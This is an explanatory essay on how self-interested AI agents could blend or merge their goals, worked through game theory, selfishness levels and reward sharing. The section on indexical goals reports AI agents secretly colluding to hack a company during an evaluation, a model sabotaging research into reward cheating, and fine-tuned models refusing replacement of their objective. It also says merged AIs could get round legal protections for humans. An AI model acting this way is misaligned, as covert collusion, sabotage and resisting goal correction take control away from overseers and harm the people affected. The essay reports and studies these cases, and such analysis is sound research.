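# Partial value blending versus full goal replacement for self-interested AI agents

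## Selfish goals, merged goals and the options in between

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When two agents each care only about their own results, each can often gain by harming the other, and both can end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One proposed remedy is full replacement, in which both agents give up their old goals and adopt a single goal that counts the results of both. Alternatively, an agent can give its partner's results some weight, but less than its own. It can change its goal only temporarily, or only if its partner makes a matching change. The two agents can also keep their goals and build a separate system that pursues the merged goal for them. These options differ in how much of the gain from cooperation they secure and how much incentive to cheat they leave.

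### The prisoner's dilemma

Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome under a given action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest sum.

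The standard model of two colliding goals is the prisoner's dilemma. Think of two agents that share a server. Each can keep to a fair share of the capacity (cooperate) or grab more (defect), and each must choose before it sees what the other does. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 6, B gets 6 (total 12) | A gets 0, B gets 10 (total 10) |
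| A defects | A gets 10, B gets 0 (total 10) | A gets 2, B gets 2 (total 4) |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, for the temptation to defect alone (10); R, for the reward of mutual cooperation (6); P, for the punishment of mutual defection (2); and S, for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0).

Suppose A and B each care only about their own payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 10 by defecting and 6 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 2 each, though they could have had 6 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switched to cooperation while the other defected would get 0 instead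 of 2.

### Goals that refer to "me"

Agents A and B can have identically worded goals and still conflict. Both want to "maximise my payoff", but "my" refers to A in one agent's goal and to B in the other's. Such a term is indexical, meaning that what it refers to depends on who holds the goal. An impersonal goal, such as "maximise the number of trees on Earth", doesn't need the word "me" and means the same thing whoever holds it. Two agents with that goal might disagree about where to plant, but neither could win at the other's expense.

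How would one build an agent with a selfish goal? Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, described three designs:

- In the perception design, the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. The example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run.
- In the fixed-description design, utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and it contains a detailed description of one individual, written in when the agent was created.
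- In the narrowing design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until only it is left.

Dai argues that the perception and narrowing designs are unstable, meaning that an agent built either way would want to be built differently if it examined itself. He tests them with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent does best to be the kind that pays. After tails, an agent that now counts only the tails world refuses, because paying would only lose it money.

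In the discussion under the post, Dai gives a simpler case against the perception design. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes the chooser will pick the two units, since it could turn out to be either copy. With even odds, the egoist gets 1 unit on average if the chooser picks the two units and 0.5 if the chooser picks the one (own calculation). But the chooser is also an egoist and takes the one unit for itself. So the original would want to rewrite itself before the copying.

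According to Dai, an AI of the narrowing design would decide that a static copy of its current values serves those values best, and would rewrite itself into the fixed-description design. He does not specify what an agent of the perception design would become, only that it would want to be some other kind of agent. He thinks humans may have started with either of these unstable designs and since moved to a fixed one. He also suggests that humans might decide the narrowing was a mistake and reverse it, though someone who reversed it completely would no longer be selfish.

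One commenter doubted that a selfish agent needs a detailed description of itself, because it can simply point to itself. A file position stored in a computer's memory works similarly, leading to the right data on that computer but to something else on another. The comparison fits indexical goals and shows why they are awkward to share. If A copies "maximise my payoff" into B, B will try to maximise its own payoff rather than A's.

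Freezing a selfish goal fixes this problem but doesn't end the conflict. Suppose A now wants "A's payoff" to be high and B wants "B's payoff" to be high. Both goals are impersonal in form, so a stranger given A's goal would work for A. But the payoffs in the table are unchanged, so both agents still defect. Freezing does make it possible to add the two goals together, because "A's payoff plus B's payoff" means the same thing in both agents.

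### Merging by adding goals together

Dai had raised the idea of adding goals some years earlier. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that do. Companies that trade spend money on bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep the larger firm's employees working in its owners' interests. Dai thought merging, by which he meant something like creating a third AI, might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

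Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, took the idea further, arguing that AIs could become unified agents by combining their utility functions, and so coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. AIs that can merge would not need laws between them. Dai thought this would probably defeat a protection proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, which would put the safer AI at a competitive disadvantage.

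Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise treat a change of goal as a strategic move. An AI might rewrite its utility function to cooperate, make promises or threaten more effectively, provided that others can at least partly observe the function.

As for what the merged goal should be, Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between distant civilisations, argues that the full gains from trade require everyone to maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the collaborators' utility functions. Full replacement in the running example means just that. Both agents now rank outcomes by A's payoff plus B's payoff, where "payoff" still means material payoff, what each agent receives by the standard of its original selfish goal. The motive to defect then disappears in two steps (own calculation):

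1. Suppose B cooperates. If A defects, A's material payoff rises by 4, from 6 to 10, and B's falls by 6, from 6 to 0. The total drops from 12 to 10. A now cares about the total, so A prefers to cooperate.
2. Suppose B defects. If A defects too, A's material payoff rises by 2, from 0 to 2, and B's falls by 8, from 10 to 2. The total drops from 10 to 4, and A again prefers to cooperate.

Cooperation is now the dominant choice for A and, by symmetry, for B. Nobody has to watch or punish anyone. Defecting still brings the defector the same material gain as before, but it lowers the shared total, which is all the defector now cares about. The same reasoning applies to any game in which both agents rank outcomes alike, because a move that lowers the shared total is bad for the agent that makes it.

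Sharing a goal does not guarantee the best result in every game. Two agents with identical goals can still get stuck, each waiting for the other, when an improvement requires both to change their actions at the same time. Merging goals also requires someone to decide how to weight A's payoff against B's, because utility numbers have no natural common unit. If A's payoff has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w, mutual cooperation scores 6 for any w, and the outcome in which only A defects scores 10w. When w is above 0.6, A's lone defection scores higher than mutual cooperation, so under the shared goal B cooperates and receives nothing (own calculation). While still selfish, B would have rejected that merger, since it could get 2 without it.

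### The doubt about explicit utility functions

All this assumes that an AI has a utility function that someone could find and add to another, which critics of the merging proposal doubt. Current AI systems are neural networks, and whatever they value may be spread through billions of learned numbers that nobody can write out as a formula. On this view, merging the utility functions of AIs is little more plausible than merging those of humans. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that neither watching an agent's behaviour nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, two AIs negotiating a merger would have no neutral way to check each other's goals.

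Defenders of merging reply that the AIs may not need a formula. They could isolate the parts of each network that encode its values and optimise for a weighted average of the two outputs, though bargaining over the weights would probably still require inspecting the networks. AIs whose values are easy to separate out might also outcompete the rest because they can merge. If AIs can't merge this way, two of them could negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor that has the agreed values.

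These replies show that merging is conceivable, but not that it is easy, as originally claimed. The hard part is locating values inside a network or trusting a successor to carry the agreed ones. The two-step argument above is less vulnerable to these difficulties because it only needs agents to choose as if they ranked outcomes by the shared total, whatever goes on inside them.

### Whether training produces indexical goals

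If trained models had purely impersonal goals, there would be less selfishness for blending to reduce. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many potential misaligned AIs either to have clearly self-regarding preferences or to be quite unsure what they would value on reflection. Much of the recent argument concerns a hypothetical model that wants reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes whose reward such a model would want in terms of "terminal allies", the set of actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. The set might include every action in a training episode (roughly one scored task) or, at the extreme, only a single action.

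*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) compares a self limited to the current episode with a wider one, such as every model that runs on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a network). The wider self has an early advantage because the text that models learn from refers to an AI by a single name, and developers then train one consistent character across all running copies. Interaction between episodes favors the narrower self. For example, if a model earns a separate reward for confessing how it cheated on an earlier task, a model that cared about all its copies might keep quiet so that developers would not close the loophole, and would score worse on the confession. The post assigns 55% to models that want reward for the current episode only. The other 45% is split between models that hide their wider aim to protect it from training (25%) and models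 with a wider aim that do not (20%).

Alex Meinke, who has studied scheming in language models, finds it plausible that training against other agents forces goals to become indexical, but he expects current training to contain many more situations that give a model a reason to identify with its other instances. For example, models now often hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, or continue from a summary after the system has compressed their earlier work. Meinke also cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then sabotaged research into such cheating, apparently so that future instances could get reward easily. This evidence is weak, since researchers had built the model to cheat.

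Evidence from deployed systems is also mixed. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and some gave up their own scores to help the others. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI had trained agents on a shared group reward, which would teach them to make such sacrifices. By contrast, *Liquid intelligence* reports a small study in which Sol, one of the models involved, was barely more willing than the much older GPT-4.1-nano to cooperate with copies of itself in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits all of them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), expects the outcome to depend on the training. Fully cooperative training encourages agents to defer to the group, rewards for individual contribution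 encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and competitive training encourages exploitation. Even copies of the same model can work against each other, and Claude agents with conflicting tasks have sabotaged one another.

An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that what "me" refers to is easy to change. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues stating what the model's "I" is: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes. When asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was them, models trained to identify with their goal said yes in 80% of responses, models trained to identify with their running process never did, and models without this fine-tuning did less than 1% of the time.

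The same training also affected how often the models refused a proposal to replace their objective, as full goal replacement would require. Models that identified with their goal refused 8 percentage points more often than untrained models, while those that identified with their family refused at least 17 points less often. These results come from multiple-choice answers to invented scenarios, with one training run per variant, so they may not reflect how the models would act in practice. Still, they suggest that an agent's willingness to give up its goal depends partly on whether it identifies with that goal.

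### Three options short of full replacement

Partial blending keeps a term for the agent's own payoff. If agents A and B receive material payoffs a and b, A maximises a + αb and B maximises b + αa, where α is the weight each agent gives one unit of its partner's payoff relative to one unit of its own. At α = 0 both are selfish. At α = 1 both maximise a + b, which is full replacement with equal weights. In between, the two utilities differ by (1 − α)(a − b), so the disagreement shrinks as α grows and vanishes only at 1 (own calculation). *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* describes a similar setting, called "team spirit", that OpenAI used when training a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2. It ranged from 0 to 1 and determined how much each agent cared about the team's average reward relative to its own.

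The added term can take two forms, a distinction that came up in the discussion under Dai's post on selfish values. An agent can adopt either its current estimate of what the partner wants or a pointer to whatever the partner actually wants. If the estimate proves wrong, only an agent with the pointer will stop acting on it.

A change of goal can also be conditional or revocable. A conditional change takes effect only if the partner makes a matching one. A revocable change can be undone by the agent alone, by agreement or by a timer. Either kind can apply to partial blending or full replacement.

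A joint agent is a separate system that pursues the merged goal on its owners' behalf. The owners themselves stay as selfish as they were, including in their dealings with the system they built.

The share of gains captured allows a comparison between all of these. It is the rise in total material payoff over the selfish outcome, divided by the largest possible rise. In the running example the selfish total is 4 and the best total is 12, so the share is (total − 4) / 8. Mutual cooperation scores 100% and mutual defection 0%. Because the measure uses only the total, it does not show who receives the gain. If one agent cooperates and the other defects, the total is 10 and the share is 75% (own calculation), even though the cooperator gets 0 and would have had 2 if both had stayed selfish.

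## How much weight on a partner's payoff two agents need

Suppose agents A and B adopt the same weight α, so that A maximises its own material payoff plus α times B's, and B maximises its own plus α times A's. The weight affects an agent's choice only if it changes which action scores highest on this blended goal. A small weight may therefore change nothing, while a slightly larger one turns defection into cooperation.

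### Two cut-offs in the prisoner's dilemma

Start with the case where B cooperates. If A cooperates as well, both get R, and A values that outcome at R + αR. If A defects, A gets T and B gets S, which A values at T + αS. Cooperating is at least as good for A when R + αR ≥ T + αS, which rearranges to

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

The top of the fraction is what A would gain by defecting, and the bottom is what B would lose. A cooperates if B's loss, multiplied by α, is at least as large as A's gain. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, call this cut-off α*. It is the smallest weight at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single encounter.

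Now suppose B defects. If A cooperates, A gets S and B gets T. If A defects too, both get P. Cooperating is at least as good for A when S + αT ≥ P + αP, or

α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

If B defects and A cooperates instead of defecting, A gives up P − S and B gains T − P. When A puts enough weight on B's payoff for B's gain to outweigh A's loss, A would rather let B exploit it than defect as well.

For the shared server, with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, Alger and Weibull calculate that α* is 2/3 and that the cut-off against a defector is 1/4. If B cooperates, A gains 4 by defecting and B loses 6. If B defects, A loses only 2 by cooperating and B gains 8, so A needs less concern for B in order to cooperate.

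Defection is still dominant when an agent's weight on its partner's payoff is below 1/4. If two agents each value a unit of the other's payoff a fifth as much as a unit of their own, both defect, just as selfish agents would, and get none of the gains from cooperation.

Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best choice is the opposite of its partner's. At α = 1/2, for example, the agents value the four outcomes like this (own calculation):

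| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A: 9, B: 9 | A: 5, B: 10 |
| A defects | A: 10, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A prefers to defect if B cooperates (10 against 9) and to cooperate if B defects (5 against 3). Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in which neither agent picks its action at random, and in each of them one agent defects while the other cooperates. The material payoffs are then 10 and 0, so the pair captures 75% of the gains, but the agent that cooperates gets none of them. If the two expect to meet again, their reluctance to answer defection with defection also weakens the threat of punishment.

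Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. Each cooperates with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α). At α = 1/2 this probability is 2/3, the pair captures 78% of the gains on average, and each agent's expected payoff is about 5.1, but both defect one time in nine. At α = 0.3 the pair captures only 22% of the gains (own calculation).

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when each agent weights its partner's payoff at least 2/3 as heavily as its own, and it becomes the only equilibrium just above that threshold. The agents then capture all the gains from cooperation even if each still values its own payoff more than its partner's, so full goal replacement would add nothing in this game. Selfish agents that trade shares of their rewards reach the same threshold when each keeps 60% and hands over 40%.

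Other payoffs can put the cut-offs in the opposite order. With R = 8 and P = 4, Alger and Weibull find that α* drops to 1/4 while the cut-off against a defector rises to 2/3. An agent with weight 1/2 then does whatever it expects its partner to do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the agents may capture all of the gain from cooperation or none of it. The order depends on whether an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S).

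If the two temptations are equal, the cut-offs coincide and there is no middle range. This happens whenever an agent's choice has the same effects whatever its partner does. For example, if cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, both cut-offs are 1/3, the agent's loss divided by the partner's gain (own calculation).

### The selfishness level of a game

Apt and Schäfer (2014), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much players must care about others to reach the best outcome in many kinds of games. They add to each player's payoff L times the total payoff of all players, including the player's own. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest L at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a pure equilibrium.

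The level L differs from the weight α because the total includes the player's own payoff. With two agents and material payoffs a and b, A's goal is a + L(a + b), or (1 + L)a + Lb. Dividing by 1 + L gives a + [L/(1 + L)]b, so α = L/(1 + L). A level of 1 corresponds to a weight of 1/2, a level of 9 to 0.9, and an infinite level to 1.

For each way a player could profit by abandoning the outcome with the highest total payoff, Apt and Schäfer divide the player's gain by the fall in the total. The level is the largest of these ratios. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, they use the one whose largest ratio is smallest. In the server dilemma, a lone defector gains 4 while the total falls by 2, so the level is 2. This converts to the same weight of 2/3 as before (own calculation).

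Researchers define altruistic goals in several ways, so the weights are easy to confuse. Apt and Schäfer describe four versions and prove that one can convert between them. The weight that solves the server dilemma is 2 if L multiplies the total payoff, 2/3 if it applies only to the partner's payoff, and 0.4 if the agent divides a weight of 1 between its own payoff and its partner's. If the agent divides that weight between its own payoff and the average payoff, the weight on the average is 0.8 (own calculation).

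A small change in the rules can greatly change the weight that agents need. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that amount plus a bonus, and the other receives the same amount minus a penalty equal to the bonus. Selfish players undercut each other down to 2, although both could have received 100. Apt and Schäfer find a selfishness level of one less than the bonus, divided by two. In terms of α, the players need a weight of 1/3 if the bonus is 2, and about 0.82 if it is 10 (own calculation).

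They also study games in which players split the cost of whatever facilities they use. Suppose A needs a machine that costs 10. B can share it and pay 5, or rent a smaller machine for 2. Sharing is cheaper overall, at 10 rather than 12. But renting the smaller machine would save B 3 and cost A an extra 5, so B shares only if its weight on A's costs is at least 3/5. The required weight approaches 1 as the large machine's cost rises relative to the small one's (own calculation).

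### Infinite levels and small losses

For some games Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level, meaning no weight below 1 is enough to make the best outcome a pure equilibrium. One example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players' payoffs always sum to zero, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. The level is infinite only because the game has no pure equilibrium, and it falls to zero if players may randomise.

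Cournot competition is a more revealing example. Firms choose how much of the same product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms earn a profit of 12 minus total output on every unit they sell. If A makes x units and B makes y, A's profit is x(12 − x − y). Selfish firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If they made 3 units each, they would earn 18 each.

No weight below 1 keeps the firms at 3 units each. If A makes an extra 0.1 units, its profit rises by 0.29 and B's falls by 0.30. A's gain is therefore 29 times the fall in their combined profit, which is only 0.01. This ratio grows without limit as the extra output shrinks toward zero (own calculation).

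But the firms need not return to the selfish outcome. If each firm puts weight α on the other's profit, A chooses x to maximise x(12 − x − y) + αy(12 − x − y). Setting the derivative to zero gives 12 − 2x − (1 + α)y = 0. B's condition is symmetric, so each firm makes 12/(3 + α) units. At α = 1/2, each makes about 3.43 units and their joint profit is 35.27. This captures about 82% of the possible gain of 4, and a weight of 1/4 captures 52% (own calculation). These figures count only the firms' profits. As α rises, the firms produce less and their customers pay more, so two sellers with a merged goal are in effect a cartel.

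Agents can also lose all the gains from cooperation when the level is infinite. In Bertrand competition, another of Apt and Schäfer's examples, two firms choose prices instead of quantities, and the cheaper firm makes all the sales. With the same customers as before, the firms could earn 18 each by both charging the monopoly price. If A undercuts B by a tiny amount, A earns almost 36 and B earns nothing. A gains almost 18 and B loses 18, so A undercuts at any weight below 1. The same reasoning applies at every lower price that still yields a profit, so the only pure equilibrium is for both firms to sell at cost and earn nothing. Partial blending therefore captures 0% of the gains, even at a weight of 0.99 (own calculation).

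The selfishness level measures how much concern for each other the agents need to reach the best outcome, but it is a poor guide to what they lose if they fall short. Apt and Schäfer prove that the two are unrelated. For any finite selfishness level above zero, and any ratio above 1 between the best total and the best equilibrium's total, they can construct a game that has both. The formula for α* helps explain this, because it does not contain P, the payoff for mutual defection. If mutual defection on the shared server paid 5.9 each instead of 2, α* would still be 2/3, but the most the agents could gain together would shrink from 8 to 0.2 (own calculation).

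### The argument for maximising the same sum

Two agents that deal with each other for a long time will have many chances to help each other, some very valuable and some barely worth what the helper gives up. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses such choices to argue that a weight below 1 on the partner's payoff always wastes some value. Oesterheld has distant civilisations in mind, but the argument applies to any two agents.

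Suppose two similarly placed agents must each sometimes choose between a benefit of x for itself and a slightly larger benefit, x + ε, for the other. Both would do better over time if each always chose the larger benefit. An agent that puts weight α on its partner's payoff will choose the larger benefit only if α(x + ε) is at least x. At α = 0.9, for example, it keeps 10 for itself rather than give its partner 11. For any weight below 1, the agent keeps the benefit if ε is small enough.

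Oesterheld adds that agents with biased weights would have reason to bargain again. They still maximise different goals, so they could trade further, with each giving the other a little more weight. Such trades would remain possible until both maximised the same impartially weighted sum. Oesterheld is moderately confident that any biased compromise could be changed to make some agent better off without making another worse off, but offers no formal proof.

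This argument holds for agents that sometimes have the chance to do a favour whose benefit only just exceeds its cost. An agent with weight α does a favour if α times the benefit is at least the cost, so it skips every favour whose benefit-to-cost ratio lies between 1 and 1/α, even though two agents that took turns doing such favours would both be better off. The argument doesn't hold for every game. A weight of 2/3 already captures all the gains in the server dilemma, because that game has only a few outcomes and the gaps between them are large.

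How much this matters depends on how many favours fall in that range and how much they are worth. Suppose each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by a benefit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. Favours with a benefit above 1 are worth doing. With weight 1/2, an agent does only those with a benefit of at least 2. It skips half of the worthwhile favours but captures 75% of the possible net gain, because the ones it skips are worth the least. With weight 0.8, it skips an eighth of them and captures about 98% of the net gain. With a weight below 1/3, it does no favours (own calculation).

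The table compares the share of gains captured at four weights, using the pure equilibria of the server dilemma and of the two kinds of competition (own calculation):

| Weight α | Server dilemma | Firms choosing quantities | Firms choosing prices | Favours worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% | 100% |

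For favours and for firms choosing quantities, the loss near full weight shrinks roughly with the square of the remaining bias, 1 − α, so halving the bias cuts the loss to about a quarter. Oesterheld is right that these agents cannot capture everything without a common goal, but they gain little by going from nearly full weight to full weight. This would not hold if most favours were barely worthwhile. For example, if no benefit exceeded 1.25 times the cost, an agent with weight 0.8 would capture practically nothing.

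Impartial weights also don't require each agent to spend half its effort on its partner. Oesterheld points out that an agent that is very unsure what a collaborator values will rarely be able to act on those values, however much weight it gives them.

### Weighting a partner's whole utility

So far the added term has been the partner's material payoff. An agent could instead put weight on its partner's whole utility, including any concern the partner has for others. If both agents do this, the definitions are circular, because A's utility depends on B's and B's depends on A's.

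*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when people whose utilities depend on each other's still each have one definite set of preferences over who gets what. The answer uses dominant-diagonal matrices, which are roughly grids of numbers in which each diagonal entry outweighs the others in its row combined. For two agents that each put weight β on the other's utility, the condition is that β is less than 1 (own calculation).

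Substitution removes the circularity. Let A's utility be u = a + βv and B's be v = b + βu, where a and b are still the material payoffs. Putting the formula for v into the formula for u gives u = a + βb + β²u, so u = (a + βb)/(1 − β²). The denominator is a fixed positive number and affects no choice, so A acts as if it maximised a + βb. With utilities defined this way, a weight on the partner's utility leads to the same behaviour as an equal weight on its payoff (own calculation).

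An agent that divides its concern equally between its own payoff and its partner's utility may still give its own payoff more weight than its partner's. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011), which builds on Bergstrom's model, considers such an agent, whose utility is half its own payoff plus half its partner's utility. The agent is impartial towards a selfish partner, because a selfish partner's utility is just its payoff. But when two such agents meet, half of the partner's utility consists of concern for the first agent. By Jamison's general formula, each agent's utility is then two thirds its own payoff plus one third its partner's, so it gives its partner's payoff only half the weight it gives its own.

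On the shared server, a half-and-half agent cooperates more reliably with a selfish partner than with another half-and-half agent. It always cooperates with the selfish partner, getting 0 while the partner gets 10. Two half-and-half agents are in the Chicken range, where one of them may defect (own calculation). Jamison finds the same tendency in another prisoner's dilemma, where it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with an altruistic one. Defection hurts the selfish player more, because the altruist also values the defector's gain, which offsets part of its own loss.

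At higher weights on the other agent's utility, the equations that define the two utilities can have no solution or an absurd one. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) borrows an example from the economist David Pearce in which each of two people has a utility equal to 1 plus the other's utility. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. If each person's utility is instead their own payoff plus twice the other's utility, the equations have a solution, but both utilities rise when either payoff falls. Jamison treats the calculation as a process in which each player repeatedly updates its utility in response to the other's. With a weight of 2 and positive payoffs, both utilities then grow without limit.

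A and B can't merge their goals by each putting weight 1 on the other's current utility, because the definition is circular and gives them no usable goal. They can reach full replacement by adding up their material payoffs instead. An agent that holds a pointer to whatever its partner wants can have the same problem, because the partner's full goal may point back to the agent's own. The pointer should therefore lead to what the partner wants for itself.

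Ray and Vohra also prove a result that might seem to strongly favor utility weights. In the situations they study, other people's actions affect a player only through those people's utilities. If the utilities always have a single, stable solution and respond smoothly to one another, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The result holds whether the players feel love, hate or a mix of the two toward each other.

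It does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, though, because B's defection on the shared server harms A directly by taking capacity, regardless of B's payoff. Ray and Vohra show that a prisoner's dilemma fits their framework only if one gives up either the single stable solution or the smooth response. The same is true of games in which two players need to match choices and can settle on the worse match.

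### Bad equilibria under a shared goal

Full goal replacement can also leave agents stuck with a worse outcome when they benefit from making the same choice. Alger and Weibull consider players who each follow one of two norms and benefit from every other player who follows the same one. Everyone does better if all follow the better norm, but all following the worse norm is also an equilibrium, however altruistic the players are. Suppose two agents, A and B, can exchange data in either of two formats. They get 3 each if both use the new format, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If B uses the old format and A switches alone, the total falls from 2 to 0. An agent that cares only about the total therefore stays with the old format, just as a selfish agent would (own calculation).

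Full goal replacement does not guarantee cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. With T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0, the two agents' payoffs total 16 if both cooperate, 12 if both defect, and 10 if only one defects. A weight of 1/4 on the partner's payoff is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But if both agents are defecting, one that switches to cooperation lowers the total from 12 to 10, so both could fully share a goal and still defect (own calculation). This can happen whenever 2P is greater than T + S. In the running example, 2P is 4 and T + S is 10, which is why merging the goals there makes cooperation dominant.

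Competing firms can also get stuck under a fully shared goal. If two firms both sell at cost, neither has a reason to raise its price alone, because customers would buy from the other firm and the joint profit would stay at zero. Firms that choose quantities can fail to coordinate, because only the total matters and any split of 6 units between them is an equilibrium. If A makes all 6 while B, expecting an even split, makes 3, they earn 27 together, less than the 32 that selfish firms would earn (own calculation).

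The selfishness level does not detect these failures, because it requires only that some equilibrium be best. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be best but decided against it because the level would often be infinite. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The selfishness level is zero because both choosing A is already an equilibrium, but both choosing B is also an equilibrium at every weight.

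A different kind of concern can remove some bad equilibria. Alger and Weibull compare altruists with "moralists". A moralist puts weight 1 − κ on its actual payoff and weight κ on the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. In the data-format example, a moralist whose partner uses the old format scores 1 by staying with it. Switching to the new format scores 3κ, because its actual payoff would be 0 but it would get 3 if both switched, so moralists switch if κ is above 1/3. On the shared server, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for moralists once κ reaches 1/2, compared with the 2/3 that altruists need (own calculation).

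But moralists can do harm when others do not follow them. In a large enough group of selfish players who all keep to the worse norm, a moralist may switch to the better one alone, which leaves everyone else with one fewer player to match with. An altruist would keep to the worse norm, because it considers only the effects of its own switch.

Other agents need no such reasoning, because their goal doesn't require them to coordinate. Oesterheld gives the case where the total is a sum of separate parts and each agent's actions affect only one part. Each agent can then maximise its own part without predicting what the others will do. The favours above meet this condition as long as the value of one favour doesn't depend on which others the agents do. A goal such as having at least one proof of a theorem does require coordination, because a second proof adds nothing and two agents may duplicate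 each other's work. Oesterheld warns that imperfectly following a plan that depends on several agents can be disastrous, and that agents who know different things may not arrive at the same plan.

If the agents can talk, a shared goal makes these problems much easier to solve. Two agents stuck with the old data format both want to switch, so A can announce that it will use the new one and B has no reason to doubt it. Partial blending does not guarantee that announcements will be believable. On the shared server with weight 1/2, each agent values defecting alone at 10 and giving way at 5. Each wants the other to believe that it will defect, so the other has little reason to trust an announcement unless the agent making it can commit to it.

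## Larger groups, copies, and agents trained to share rewards

In a group of more than two agents, one agent's act can affect all of its partners. The weight it needs to put on each partner may be no higher than in a pair. But if the agents come to care about each other by sharing their rewards, each may have to give away far more of its own reward than it would in a pair.

### Reward exchange

Agents can gain a stake in each other's success without changing their goals. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call one such arrangement reward exchange. Each of n agents signs a binding agreement to keep a share s of its future reward and to split the rest equally among the other n − 1. If agent i earns r, it ends up with

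s × r + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of what the others earn).

The agent is as selfish as before, but its income now depends partly on what its partners earn. It keeps a share s of each unit it earns and receives a share (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each unit a partner earns. The weight α is the second share divided by the first, so s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)α).

When s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal part of everyone's earnings, so all of them want to maximize the total, as they would after full replacement. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if each act of cooperation raises the total, so s = 1/n is always low enough to make cooperation dominant. They look for the largest s that still makes cooperation dominant and call it the game's self-interest level.

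In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner, a defector gains s but loses its part of the partner's 3, which is 3(1 − s). These are equal at s = 3/4, so an agent does better by cooperating when each keeps less than three quarters of its reward. In their symmetric three-player version, cooperating gives 3/2 to each of the two partners, and the threshold falls to 3/5.

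The weight on each partner is 1/3 in both games, because a defector gains 1 and its partners together lose 3, however many of them share the loss. The share an agent keeps falls as partners are added, because it can give away each unit of reward only once. With one partner, it can keep 3/4 and give away 1/4, a third as much. With two partners, it must give each a third of what it keeps, so it keeps 3/5 and gives each partner 1/5.

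The table shows how this continues in larger groups. The third column (own calculation) extends the shared-server dilemma to these groups. Each agent chooses one action to play against all the others and receives its average payoff.

| Agents | Share kept at weight 1/3 | Share kept at weight 2/3 (shared server) | Share kept under equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
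| 10 | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1% |

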